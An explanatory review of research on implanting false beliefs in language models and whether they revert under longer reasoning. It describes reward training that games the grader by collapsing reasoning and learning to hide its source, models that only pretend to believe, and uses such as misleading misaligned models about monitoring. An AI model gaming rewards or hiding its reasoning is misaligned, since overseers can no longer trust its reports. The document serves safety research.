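# Reversion of implanted beliefs in language models under extended reasoning

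## Implanted facts and what counts as reversion

An implanted fact is a claim, usually a false one, that researchers have put into a language model by training it, editing its weights or prompting it. In a standard example, a model trained on many recipes says to bake a cake at 350°F, the temperature recipes commonly give. Researchers then train it further on text in which professional bakers use 450°F, and it answers 450°F when asked. If the model reasons at length before answering and now says 350°F, it has reverted to its prior knowledge, meaning what it believed about the question before the implantation. This counts as reversion even though the model still states the implanted fact when asked directly.

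The evidence is mixed on whether models revert under extended reasoning. Facts that researchers implant by editing the weights directly often do not persist once the model reasons. Facts that they teach through thousands of machine-written documents mostly persisted in the best-known test, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025), though those that contradict basic world knowledge proved fragile under other kinds of scrutiny. The cake model did not revert in a transcript from that paper. Its reasoning mentions that 350°F is common advice and compares the two temperatures, but after nearly 1,000 tokens its answer is still 450°F.

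A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers set during pretraining by having the model predict the next token across an enormous quantity of web pages, books and code. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining, including the 350°F figure. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller, more selective body of text. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on conversations between a user and an assistant. The resulting instruction-tuned model answers questions, whereas a purely pretrained one might simply continue the document. Many newer models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, that works through the question before the final answer. The thinking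 budget is the number of tokens a model may or must use for that trace.

There are practical reasons for wanting a model to believe something false. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) propose overwriting hazardous knowledge with wrong information, setting traps in which a misaligned model would reveal itself by acting on a false belief, and misleading such a model about how closely its developers monitor it. These uses fail if the model can reason its way back to the truth. Wang and colleagues note that this could happen if an agent on a long task comes across information that points to the true fact, reasons about it, and abandons the implanted belief.

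### Three ways to implant a fact

The easiest method is a system prompt, text that an operator places before the conversation. The weights do not change, so the model keeps everything it learned about cakes in pretraining, and the false claim lasts only as long as the prompt does. To give this method a fair chance, Slocum and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts for each fact, making them as convincing as possible. They kept the one that made the model agree most with the false version when it was shown both versions side by side.

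A direct weight edit replaces one stored association by making a calculated change to selected weights, without ordinary training. The standard example changes "The capital of France is Paris" so that the model links France to Rome. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, a recent method of this kind that edits a single layer of the network. This kind of edit suits one-line facts, but their facts took several paragraphs to describe. They therefore split each description into single-sentence claims and had another model rephrase every claim as a subject with an old object and a new one. This was difficult because a claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" has too little context for the model to connect it with the others. Adding enough context for the claim to stand alone makes the internal representation that the edit targets less clear.

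Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) lets ordinary training determine which weights change. Researchers have a language model write many documents that treat the implanted fact as true, then fine-tune the target model on them as if they were more pretraining text. The target learns to predict articles, textbooks and reports from a world in which bakers set their ovens to 450°F, without ever being instructed to believe anything.

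### How synthetic document finetuning works

Wang and colleagues published the pipeline in April 2025, taking most of its steps from earlier alignment research and adding a revision step. Slocum and colleagues built on it that October, and their version works as follows.

1. The researchers write a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the fact holds, with supporting background and consequences.
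2. A language model proposes types of document in which the fact might naturally turn up, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks.
3. For each type, the model proposes specific documents.
4. The model writes those documents in full.
5. It then criticizes and revises each one.
6. The researchers put a short fixed tag at the head of every synthetic document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
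7. They fine-tune the target model on the mixture, training it to predict the next token just as in pretraining.

Wang and colleagues added a step after the universe context in which they distilled it into a list of key facts. They then ran the document stages separately for each fact.

The universe context surrounds a false claim with supporting detail. One of the false claims in the study is that human traders unconsciously set their orders at prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. Its universe context describes a 2018 discovery by the fictional Dr. Elena Marconi, an analysis of 14 million retail trades, a brain-imaging study, and a hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23%. A model trained on documents from that world can cite these details when a question addresses the claim indirectly. The context also settles questions that a one-line claim would leave each document to answer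 differently, such as whether the year would still have the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance.

The two brainstorming stages are meant to make the documents more varied. Slocum and colleagues held the corpus at 40,000 documents and changed only the number of distinct prompts used to generate them, down to a single prompt that produced paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on the paraphrases did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tasks that use the fact indirectly, so a researcher who asked only about oven temperatures would have missed the difference.

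Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step raised belief substantially, but they corrected this in June 2025. A bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts, so some drafts were inconsistent with the intended world, and revision had been correcting them. With the bug fixed, revision raised belief by a smaller amount. Slocum and colleagues still found one round of revision worthwhile, while a second left belief unchanged or slightly lower.

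In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages for each fact. The synthetic documents average about 500 tokens each, or some 20 million tokens per fact, and cost roughly $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most facts need fewer documents, since agreement with the implanted fact typically appears between 2,000 and 10,000, and later documents mainly help with the least plausible claims. Unless they said otherwise, the researchers implanted one fact at a time in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 70 billion weights. Wang and colleagues had worked mainly with Claude 3.5 Haiku, also using 40,000 documents.

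Slocum and colleagues trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to add to them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the trained model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices whose product has a rank of at most 64. The weights that produced the answer 350°F are therefore all still in the model. The correction could cancel their effect, so the model may no longer be able to give the old answer, but no part of the procedure is designed to erase it.

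The tag and the web pages address a side effect of the training, which is that the model brings up the implanted fact where it is irrelevant. Slocum and colleagues taught one model a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and in one of their examples the drug comes up in advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy. Training on any narrow body of text tends to have this effect. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such training strongly biases a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, and that simple tools can recover the subject of the training from them. Web pages dilute the bias. With the tag, the model learns to predict the document that follows but receives no training signal on the tag itself, so it learns the content without bringing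 it up whenever the tag is missing. The side effect matters for reversion because a model that brings up the fact everywhere might repeat it throughout a long trace, and an observer could mistake that for resistance to scrutiny.

### Four classes of fact

Some false claims are much harder to implant than others. Wang and colleagues sorted theirs into three classes by plausibility, and Slocum and colleagues added a fourth, subtle facts. The class definitions refer to the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

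| Class | Example of an implanted fact | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Before-cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | News reports in the training data |
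| After-cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |

The full set has 24 facts, nine of them egregious and five in each of the other classes. The cake claim counts as egregious, even though it seems milder than the claim that the Berlin Wall was a fabrication by Western intelligence, because the rest of its universe context calls for frozen butter, a quarter cup of vanilla extract, and vinegar and boiling water in the batter. The classes are rules of thumb, but they do track difficulty, in that less plausible facts tend to survive challenge less well.

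They also affect what reversion can mean. For the cake and for gravity, the model has a definite old answer to return to, which pretraining reinforced many times. It has no such answer for an event after the cutoff, so it can at most go back to guessing or to saying that the event is beyond its knowledge, and neither counts as a return to the truth.

### Belief rate and the reversion gap

The basic measurement is simple. Researchers ask the model open-ended questions about the subject of the implanted fact, and a second language model, Claude 4 Sonnet in the work of Slocum and colleagues, grades each response. The grader sees descriptions of the true and the false version, the question, and the response, and it labels the response as agreeing with one version, agreeing with the other, or ambiguous. Slocum and colleagues discard the ambiguous ones. If *I* responses agree with the implanted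 fact and *T* agree with the true one, the belief rate is

*B* = *I* / (*I* + *T*)

The reversion gap is the belief rate when the model answers directly minus the belief rate when it reasons first:

gap = *B*(direct) − *B*(reasoned)

A gap near zero suggests that the model still holds the implanted fact after reasoning, and a large positive gap suggests reversion. The same subtraction works for other changes in setting, such as instructing the model to doubt or moving from document-style text to conversation.

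The discarded responses cause trouble. Take an invented case with 100 questions about cake, asked once directly and once with a long reasoning trace.

| Setting | Implanted (450°F) | True (350°F) | Ambiguous | Belief rate | Share of all 100 responses that assert 450°F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% | 60% |
| After reasoning | 45 | 15 | 40 | 75% | 45% |

The belief rate is 75% both times (60 of 80, then 45 of 60), so the gap is zero. Yet the model asserts the implanted fact 15 fewer times the second time. It more often does not commit to an answer, and it also gives 350°F less often, so the change is not a return to prior knowledge. The implanted fact has still weakened, which the formula cannot detect.

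Long reasoning would also be expected to produce more ambiguous responses. Under the grader's instructions for open-ended questions, a response is ambiguous if it is vague, could fit either version, or contains made-up details that match neither. For example, a response is clearly ambiguous if the model spends 1,000 tokens comparing 350°F with 450°F and concludes that the right temperature depends on the cake.

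Discarding ambiguous responses can hide a large change in belief. Depending on how those responses lean, the direct figure could be anywhere from 60% to 80% and the reasoned figure anywhere from 45% to 85%. The gap could therefore be anywhere from −25 to +35 points, so the reported gap of zero doesn't establish whether the model reverted. Discarding ambiguous responses can also create a gap when the model asserts the implanted fact just as often. If the 20 ambiguous direct responses all became true ones after reasoning, the counts would be 60 implanted, 40 true and none ambiguous. The belief rate would fall to 60%, a gap of 15 points, although the model would assert 450°F exactly as often as before. Publishing all three counts removes most of the difficulty, but sampling noise remains. With samples of this size, and treating the responses as independent, the gap has a standard error of about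 7 points, so a measured gap of 10 is weak evidence of a real difference.

Refusals raise the same problem. Wang and colleagues report that models often decline to answer open-ended questions about recent events, saying that the event falls after their cutoff. The fine-tuned model does this about 20% of the time and the unmodified model about 50%. Wang and colleagues leave these refusals out of the score, as Slocum and colleagues do for events after the cutoff. If both models gave the implanted answer in 80% of their remaining responses, each would score 80%, although over 100 questions the fine-tuned model would have asserted the false event 64 times and the unmodified model 40 times.

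Grading rules also differ between tests. For example, a response about commercial bakeries might never mention a temperature. In Slocum and colleagues' test that asks about consequences of the fact, the grader should generally treat silence about the false version as agreement with the true one. In their test that asks for rough numerical estimates, the same silence is ambiguous and the response is excluded. A fall in belief rate between those two tests could come entirely from the grading, so a reversion gap is meaningful only when both rates come from the same questions, grader and rules.

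Both research groups also use multiple-choice questions that offer the true and the false answer. These leave much less room for ambiguity, but they show the model 350°F, which is itself a hint.

### Controls

A belief rate is hard to interpret without a baseline from the unmodified model, measured with the same questions, thinking budget and grader, partly because some false claims seem plausible even to a model never trained on them. For events after the cutoff, Slocum and colleagues chose newsworthy true events that tended to be surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false versions say that the surprising event did not happen. An unmodified model often rates the false version as more likely, so it scores high without any implantation. If, for example, the trained model falls from 95% to 70% when it reasons and the unmodified model falls from 60% to 35%, reasoning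 has lowered both rates by 25 points, and the drop gives no reason to blame the implantation method.

Genuine facts need the same treatment. A long trace with instructions to look for contradictions may lead a model to reject true statements. If agreement with ordinary facts of similar obscurity drops from 95% to 80% under that pressure, then an implanted fact that drops from 90% to 70% has fallen only 5 points more, and reporting the full 20 points as reversion would exaggerate it. Researchers can also implant true facts with the same pipeline. Slocum and colleagues did this in a test of the model's activations, implanting 20 false and 20 true facts in one model and leaving another 20 unimplanted. If the implanted true facts behave like the implanted false ones, the training procedure has had an effect that doesn't depend on whether the facts are false.

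Implanting a fact can also change beliefs that nobody meant to change. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a LessWrong post, describes SDF on two small models. In the model with 3 billion weights, the new belief spread to related claims as intended, but control beliefs changed too. In the model with 8 billion weights, control beliefs were more stable, but the new belief did not always spread to related claims. A researcher who tested the smaller model only on the implanted subject would see a success and miss the changes to its control beliefs.

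A model that is only pretending to hold a belief can score well on tests for implanted beliefs. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, repeats part of the work of Wang and colleagues with a false claim about honey spoiling. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents gave scores between 48% and 78% on the original study's four belief tests. The unmodified model, told in the system prompt to pretend to believe the claim, scored 100% on all four. It stayed at or near 100% under two further changes to the prompt that Wang and colleagues had used as stress tests. Slocum and colleagues ran a similar check, but their pretending model did well on plain questions and badly when they instructed it to scrutinize its own reasoning. The wording of the instruction may explain the disagreement.

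A high belief rate on direct questions shows that a model asserts the implanted fact, but a model can do that while only playing along. If such a model then answers 350°F after a long trace, the calculated reversion gap is large even though the model has only stopped playing along.

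## Longer reasoning after training on synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues tested longer reasoning only on synthetic document finetuning, because it was the only method whose false beliefs held up when challenged. They used it to implant false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights, and measured whether the belief rate fell as the model spent more tokens on its reasoning trace. They averaged the results over six false facts, two from each of three classes.

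| Class | Implanted claim | What a reverted answer would say |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Professional bakers recommend 450°F for cakes | 350°F is the usual temperature |
| Egregious | Programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment, and 94% of code reviewers skip what follows it | There is no such convention |
| Subtle | Bedrock would rise 15 meters a year after the Antarctic ice sheet collapsed | The rebound would be far slower |
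| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Methane plays no part |
| Before-cutoff | In 2022 a US Food and Drug Administration committee voted 12-0 to recommend Relyvrio | The drug's path to approval was contested |
| Before-cutoff | In 2022 Kansas voters passed an amendment removing abortion protections, 52% to 48% | Voters rejected it, with 59% against |

The experiment leaves out facts about events after the model's training cutoff, which is appropriate because the model has no earlier belief about them to revert to. The two egregious facts it includes are fairly mild, though. The full set also contains the claims that gravity follows an inverse cube law and that 2 + 2 gives different results in different places, and the experiment included neither. In Llama 3.3 70B, the claim about code comments reached a belief rate of about 80% on open-ended questions, so training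 can implant it fairly well. The experiment gives much less information about claims that conflict with a model's firmest knowledge.

### Four ways to lengthen a trace

The simplest method was to tell the model to think for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps before responding. Other prompts asked for increasingly long and rigorous analysis from first principles, or told the model to think out loud for a simulated time, from 5 seconds to a full working day. The model has no clock, so these times can only change how much it writes and in what style.

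These prompts depend on the model to comply. Budget forcing, which Slocum and colleagues took from work by Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), sets the length exactly. A reasoning model ends its trace by producing a special token, then writes its answer. If the budget is 800 tokens and the model is about to close its trace after 300, the software running the model blocks the closing token, so the model has to continue. The software does this each time until the trace reaches 800 tokens, then ends the trace, and the model answers from what it has written so far.

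Forcing a trace to continue differs somewhat from giving the model more time to think. If the model gives the closing token a probability of 95% after 300 tokens, removing that token rescales the other 5% to 100%. The model then continues with text it had given a low probability, after already writing a conclusion. The extra 500 tokens may contain less reconsideration than 500 tokens the model generates unforced before reaching a conclusion.

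With all four methods, the prompt also instructed the model to think critically about the question, the reliability of its own knowledge and possible contradictions with other facts. The experiment therefore varied the length of skeptical reasoning. Because even the shortest setting included this instruction, any loss of belief it causes by itself has already occurred at the start of the curve. Slocum and colleagues tested similar instructions separately and found that the loss was small for most facts.

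### What happened to the belief rate

None of the four methods consistently lowered the belief rate. Slocum and colleagues call the relationship between the amount of reasoning and belief in the implanted facts negligible. They stopped at about 1,200 thinking tokens because beyond that the model repeated earlier statements until it reached the token limit. That is roughly 900 words, which is ample for a question about oven temperature but short compared with what a model might write over a long task.

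The belief rate leaves out ambiguous responses, so the flat curve doesn't show that the model committed to an answer as often after 1,200 tokens of reasoning as after none.

Longer reasoning did not reduce belief in any of the three classes of facts when Slocum and colleagues plotted each class separately. The separate plots matter because an average over all six facts could also stay flat if belief in egregious facts fell while belief in plausible ones rose. With only two facts in each class, however, one unusual fact could account for much of a class's result.

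They repeated the experiment on a harder test called Context Comparison. The model sees the full true and false universe contexts, so it doesn't need to remember 350°F, and has to reason about which context is more likely. More reasoning still did little to lower belief in the implanted facts.

If longer reasoning doesn't change the results on this test, the finding is ambiguous for egregious facts. In Llama 3.3 70B, neither system prompts nor SDF produced much agreement with egregious facts when the model could compare the two accounts. If Qwen3-32B behaves the same way, it already sided with the truth on those facts at the shortest reasoning setting, so longer reasoning had little belief left to remove. The result is more informative for subtle and before-cutoff facts, where implanted beliefs usually survive the comparison.

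### Following single traces

Slocum and colleagues also recorded whether each reasoning trace began in agreement with the implanted fact or the true one, and whether it had switched by the end. Switches were rare, at 10% or less in either direction across the facts they tested, even though the prompt had encouraged the model to look for contradictions.

This puts a limit on how much a trace can do to the belief rate after the model has taken its first position. For traces that take a side at both ends,

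change in belief rate = (share moving from true to implanted) − (share moving from implanted to true)

In a hypothetical set of 100 traces about cake, 80 start at 450°F and 20 at 350°F. If 10% of each group switches, 8 traces move to the truth and 2 move away from it, so the belief rate falls from 80% to 74%. If at most 10% of each group switches, the belief rate cannot fall by more than 10 points. The switching rate misses reversion in which the model answers 450°F when asked directly but starts its trace at 350°F and stays there. That would lower the belief rate as soon as the model began to reason, and the flat curve is evidence against it.

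The model rarely changed its position during reasoning. When it did, it typically moved from the falsehood to the truth on egregious facts and from the truth to the falsehood on more plausible ones. Reversion within the traces was therefore concentrated where prior knowledge is strongest.

Models usually don't mention the competing answer in their reasoning, but occasionally, in a longer trace, they mention both answers and reason explicitly about which is right. In the cake trace, for example, Qwen3-32B considers 350°F but still settles on 450°F. It had the correct answer in its trace and had been told to doubt what it knows, which are about the best conditions for reversion that a prompt can create without new evidence.

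Training had not erased the old answer, since the model still produced it in the trace, but the model ranked it lower. The two answers are easier to reconcile because the implanted claim concerns what professional bakers recommend. A model can accept that most people hear 350°F and still hold that professionals know better. The Kansas claim leaves less room for compromise, because the amendment either passed or failed. The researchers picked this single transcript as an illustration, so it can't show how often a model resolves the conflict this way.

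It is also unclear whether the written comparison settled the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They trained classifiers to predict the final answer from the model's activations partway through a trace. The classifiers did this far earlier than a monitor that read only the text, especially on easy recall questions. Stopping the trace once the classifier was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on these questions with similar accuracy, compared with 30% on difficult multi-step science questions.

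A question about an oven temperature tests recall, so much of a 1,000-token trace about it may come after the model has settled on an answer. The same would be true for a genuine fact. Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the classifiers detected a large shift in the model's belief. A written change of mind is therefore decent evidence that the model's belief changed. The absence of one is weaker evidence that the belief stayed the same, because their finding doesn't establish that every internal shift shows up in the text. Their models had no implanted facts, so applying this to Qwen3-32B is an extrapolation.

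### Reasoning switched on and off

Qwen 3 models allow a simpler comparison because users can turn their reasoning mode on or off. In an experiment on model size, Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts, again two from each of the three classes, in Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They ran the Qwen 3 models in both modes. If reasoning brought back prior knowledge, belief in the implanted facts should be lower with the mode on, but they report no such drop. They do mention a shortfall of about 20% for Qwen 3 on the multiple-choice and Context Comparison tests, but this was with reasoning off.

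This result isn't strong evidence that reasoning protects implanted facts. The shortfall is relative to other model families, and Slocum and colleagues had developed their pipeline on Llama 3 70B, which had the highest agreement of any model and may have suited the pipeline. Nearly every model scored close to the maximum on open-ended questions, leaving little room for a difference. Context Comparison questions also ask for reasoning, so a model with its reasoning mode off may still reason in its answer. The multiple-choice questions give a cleaner contrast, and they show the model the true answer. Even there, the reported weakness was in the mode without a reasoning trace.

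### One model for any false fact

Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for every fact or set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed inside a particular tag in its system prompt. They used this method, prompt-conditioned SDF, mainly on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion weights. When they test the model on a new fact, the false answer is in the prompt, but what the model learned about the subject in pretraining is still in its weights. Because the model reasons before it answers, it can recall that knowledge and revert to it.

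The training works as follows.

1. A language model writes a bank of 10,280 false facts in 31 subject areas, spread evenly over the same four classes that Slocum and colleagues used. Each false fact has a true counterpart.
2. Language models write a universe context and up to 500 documents for each fact. An editing pass removes hedging and any allusion to the truth.
3. Each training example opens with the tag, which contains one fact, and continues with one document about that fact. The model receives a training signal only on the document, so it learns to write text that fits whatever the tag contains.
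4. The researchers add documents about true facts, so that the tag does not become a sign of falsehood. They also add ordinary instructions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, along with the original model's answers.

The ordinary instructions were necessary. When the prompt had no tag, models trained on documents alone still asserted false facts, far more often than models trained by ordinary SDF.

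Sutradhar and Roger tested the model on held-out facts, which were absent from its training, with reasoning always enabled. Their belief rate is stricter than the one Slocum and colleagues used. A response counts only if it acts on the false fact and never names the tag or the system prompt as its source, in either the answer or the reasoning trace. A model that writes "the provided facts state that" is presumably following an instruction, since a model that had absorbed the fact would present it as its own knowledge.

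On simple questions about held-out facts, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. It is unclear whether all these figures exclude responses that cite the tag. The 0.09 is consistent with excluding them, since the original model scored 0.08 without them and 0.30 with them in a separate run. But an appendix gives a rate of about 0.54 without them for the model trained on 100 facts, well below 0.65. The rate at 10,000 facts may therefore also be lower than 0.86 when these responses are excluded.

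The variety of facts seems to matter more than the number of documents. A model trained on 40 facts with 500 documents each reached a strict rate of 0.32, while one trained on 100 facts with 100 documents each reached about 0.54 with half as many documents in total, although the two runs may have differed in other ways. Some of the success may also come from the similarity between the test and the training, since the same generator wrote the facts for both. On the generator's held-out facts, the strict rate rose from about 0.54 after 100 training facts to 0.76 after 4,000. On 50 false claims from two public datasets, it rose from about 0.16 to about 0.6 over the same range.

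In one transcript, the tag contains the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the model is asked how old the company is. The model accepts the claim in its trace, describing 1995 as a date it remembers and subtracting it from 2023 to get 28 years. It then checks the founding year only by repeating that Gates established the company in 1995, and never mentions the real date, 1976. A verification step doesn't guarantee that the model has consulted its prior knowledge, which is a reason to be careful about treating longer traces as more thorough.

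For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 ordinary SDF models, each on 10,000 documents about a single fact. Prompt-conditioned SDF came close to these models on questions about the consequences of a fact and on rough numerical estimates, for every class except after-cutoff facts. On practical tasks, such as debugging code where the right fix depends on the fact, the prompt-conditioned model cited the prompt far more often.

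Facts from after the model's knowledge cutoff are the exception, although they are among the easiest to implant with ordinary SDF. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the model knows nothing about such events, so it attributes them to the context it was given. The prompt-conditioned model also held its implanted beliefs less firmly than a model trained with ordinary SDF when a user pushed back.

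The larger trained model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the false fact in about 90% of responses after training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, but the rate of doing so without citing the tag never exceeded 20%. In most of the responses that seemed to show belief, the model was openly following the tag. Grading only the final answers would have missed this.

### Rewarding the trace

Sutradhar and Roger then tried to remove the citations with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that earn a reward. Each training prompt contained a false fact in the tag and a question about it. A second language model read the whole response, including the reasoning trace, and gave a reward of 1 if the response treated the fact as true and never named the tag or system prompt as the source, and 0 otherwise. To keep the rest of the model's behavior from drifting, they also trained it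 on ordinary instructions, rewarding it for matching the original model's answers.

Citations became less common on held-out tests, and the belief rate matched that of ordinary SDF on some of these tests. On practical tasks, the model still fell short of ordinary SDF.

The difficulty is that the reward is almost the same thing as the measurement. Before this training, a trace that doesn't mention the tag is some evidence that the model has absorbed the fact, because a model that was merely following the tag would often mention it. Reinforcement learning gives a follower the same reward for leaving the tag unmentioned as it gives a believer for believing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that has absorbed the fact leaves the tag out of 95% of its traces, and a model that merely follows the tag leaves it out of 20%. Starting from even odds, one trace that doesn't mention the tag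 raises the probability that the model has absorbed the fact to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%

If training teaches the follower to leave the tag out 90% of the time, the same trace gives

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

which is almost no evidence at all. The belief rate would have gone up in the meantime, and it would be worth less as a measurement.

This concern proved real in the failed training runs. At one setting, the model's reasoning collapsed to almost nothing on every response, and it scored the maximum belief rate of 1.0. Sutradhar and Roger at first required a minimum trace length to prevent this, but most of the shortest traces that passed reached the answer without much reasoning. They also judged that 17% of rewarded responses did not show genuine belief.

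Grading is imprecise even without reinforcement learning. In one transcript from the prompt-conditioned model, the tag contains the claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015. The trace refers to what happened "as per the given account", yet the judge marked the response as not citing its source. The case is hard to judge because the question also used the phrase "based on this account", but a reward that depends on such judgments will also reinforce the judge's mistakes.

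Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the training could teach the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing how much it believes. They took their main measurements on kinds of questions not used in training, and they looked for signs of disbelief in the model's activations. Testing on different kinds of questions helps if the model has memorized how to answer one type, but it doesn't help much if the model has learned a general habit of leaving out its source.

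This problem is smaller in the Qwen3-32B experiment because SDF trained the model on documents and did not reward it for what it wrote in a trace. When the model mentions 350°F and rejects it, SDF has not trained it to produce that reasoning. The trace may still be an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer, as the results of Boppana and colleagues suggest.

### Larger reasoning models

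The evidence for this is limited. The only experiment here that varied the length of reasoning after ordinary SDF used one 32-billion-parameter model, six facts and traces of up to about 1,200 tokens. Sutradhar and Roger kept reasoning on but did not vary its length, and their models had between 7 and 27 billion parameters. No comparable test on the larger reasoning models of 2026 has been found. Boppana and colleagues studied larger models, but their questions tested genuine knowledge rather than implanted beliefs.

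Evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. Slocum and colleagues found that larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, believed implanted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones, which they consider a good sign for using the method on future models. In prompt-conditioned SDF, the 27-billion-parameter model was much more likely than the 8-billion-parameter one to attribute the false fact to its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models could be harder to convince, because they have stronger prior knowledge and are better at noticing claims that conflict with it. They suggest that training on more false facts might offset this, but they have not tested that on models larger than 27 billion parameters.

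## Reasoning after a direct edit to the weights

Facts implanted in a model by a direct weight edit mostly disappear from its answers once it reasons. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) edited Qwen3-32B, the same model that kept its false facts under longer reasoning after SDF. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer to 97.6% of direct questions when it answered at once, but to only 35.5% when it reasoned step by step first.

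### How an edit changes one association

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, in which a weight matrix *W* multiplies a vector *k* to produce another vector, *v* = *Wk*. Locate-and-edit methods treat this multiplication as a lookup, with *k* as the key and *v* as the value. When the model reads "cake baking", the *k* at the last word represents the subject, and *v* carries what the model associates with it. Later layers use *v* to arrive at a baking temperature of 350°F. An edit changes *W* so that the same key returns a different value.

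ROME introduced this kind of edit in 2022, and MEMIT extended it to many facts at once by spreading the change over several layers. AlphaEdit adds protection for the model's other knowledge. Slocum and colleagues give an example of the input to such a method: "The optimal temperature for cake baking is", with 350°F as the old object and 450°F as the new one.

1. The researchers choose a layer. For ROME, they scramble the model's representation of the subject, restore one internal state at a time, and note which restored state brings back the original answer.
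2. They run the phrase through the model and record the key *k*\* at the last word of the subject.
3. They search for a value *v*\* that makes the model continue the phrase with 450°F.
4. They add a correction Δ*W* to the matrix so that (*W* + Δ*W*)*k*\* = *v*\*.

In its simplest form, for one fact, the correction is Δ*W* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)*u*ᵀ, where *u* is a vector that satisfies *u*·*k*\* = 1. For any other key *k*, the edited matrix returns

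(*W* + Δ*W*)*k* = *Wk* + (*u*·*k*)(*v*\* − *Wk*\*)

The number *u*·*k* is therefore the share of the edit that a given key triggers. The edited phrase triggers all of it, and a key with *u*·*k* = 0 still returns the old value. AlphaEdit avoids damaging unrelated facts by picking *u* so that *u*·*k* is close to zero for keys from a large sample of ordinary text.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model gives 350°F a score 6 points higher than 450°F as the next token, and the full edit adds 10 points to 450°F. After the set phrase, 450°F leads by 4 points. If the model is instead reasoning about a birthday sponge and has written "most recipes say to preheat the oven to", the key is different because the subject is a recipe or an oven. If *u*·*k* is 0.3, the edit adds only 3 points and 350°F still leads by 3. AlphaEdit's protection could make this worse if the sample of ordinary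 text included recipes, because the method would then preserve the original model's predictions about oven temperatures.

A long trace also contains many such lookups. If each sentence had an independent 10% chance of bringing up the old answer, ten sentences would bring it up at least once 65% of the time. A model can still reject the old answer, as Qwen3-32B did after SDF when it wrote down 350°F. But a model with a single edited association has little basis for doing so, because the edit only changes the number that follows one phrase. It adds none of the supporting detail, such as references to professional bakers, that synthetic documents supply.

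### The same weights, with and without reasoning

The experiment by Gao and colleagues is the best evidence on reversion after direct edits because it varies only whether the model reasons before answering. They edited all the facts together, then asked the same edited model each question twice, once for the final answer alone and once with step-by-step reasoning first. Their harder dataset, MQuAKE-CF, consists of counterfactual edits such as "The official language of Japan is Swedish". They dropped cases in which the unedited model could not answer the questions from its own knowledge, so the model generally had an old answer to revert to.

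The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the edited facts and on neighboring facts that should not have changed. Before any edit, the model scored 96.5% on the neighboring facts.

| Method | Edited facts, no reasoning | Edited facts, with reasoning | Neighboring facts, no reasoning | Neighboring facts, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 78.0 | 24.7 | 69.9 | 75.2 |
| MEMIT | 93.2 | 28.9 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
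| AlphaEdit | 97.6 | 35.5 | 76.1 | 80.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on answers | 100 | 99.3 | 52.7 | 68.9 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy on the edited facts by more than 50 points for all three direct methods, and it raised accuracy on the neighboring facts by about 5. This looks more like the model recovering its original knowledge than a general breakdown, which would have lowered accuracy on both. Recovering that knowledge would undo the edit and repair some of the collateral damage.

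Strictly speaking, the score still overstates reversion because it counts any answer other than the implanted one as a failure, including answers that don't match the model's prior knowledge either. The 62-point drop for AlphaEdit is best read as a loss of the implanted fact, and reversion probably accounts for a large part of it.

Rewording the question explains some, but not most, of the loss. Without reasoning, AlphaEdit's success fell from 97.6% on the original questions to 72.0% on paraphrases. Reasoning about the original questions reduced success by more than twice as much. This fits the lookup account if the model rewords the question as it reasons, though the experiment does not test that directly.

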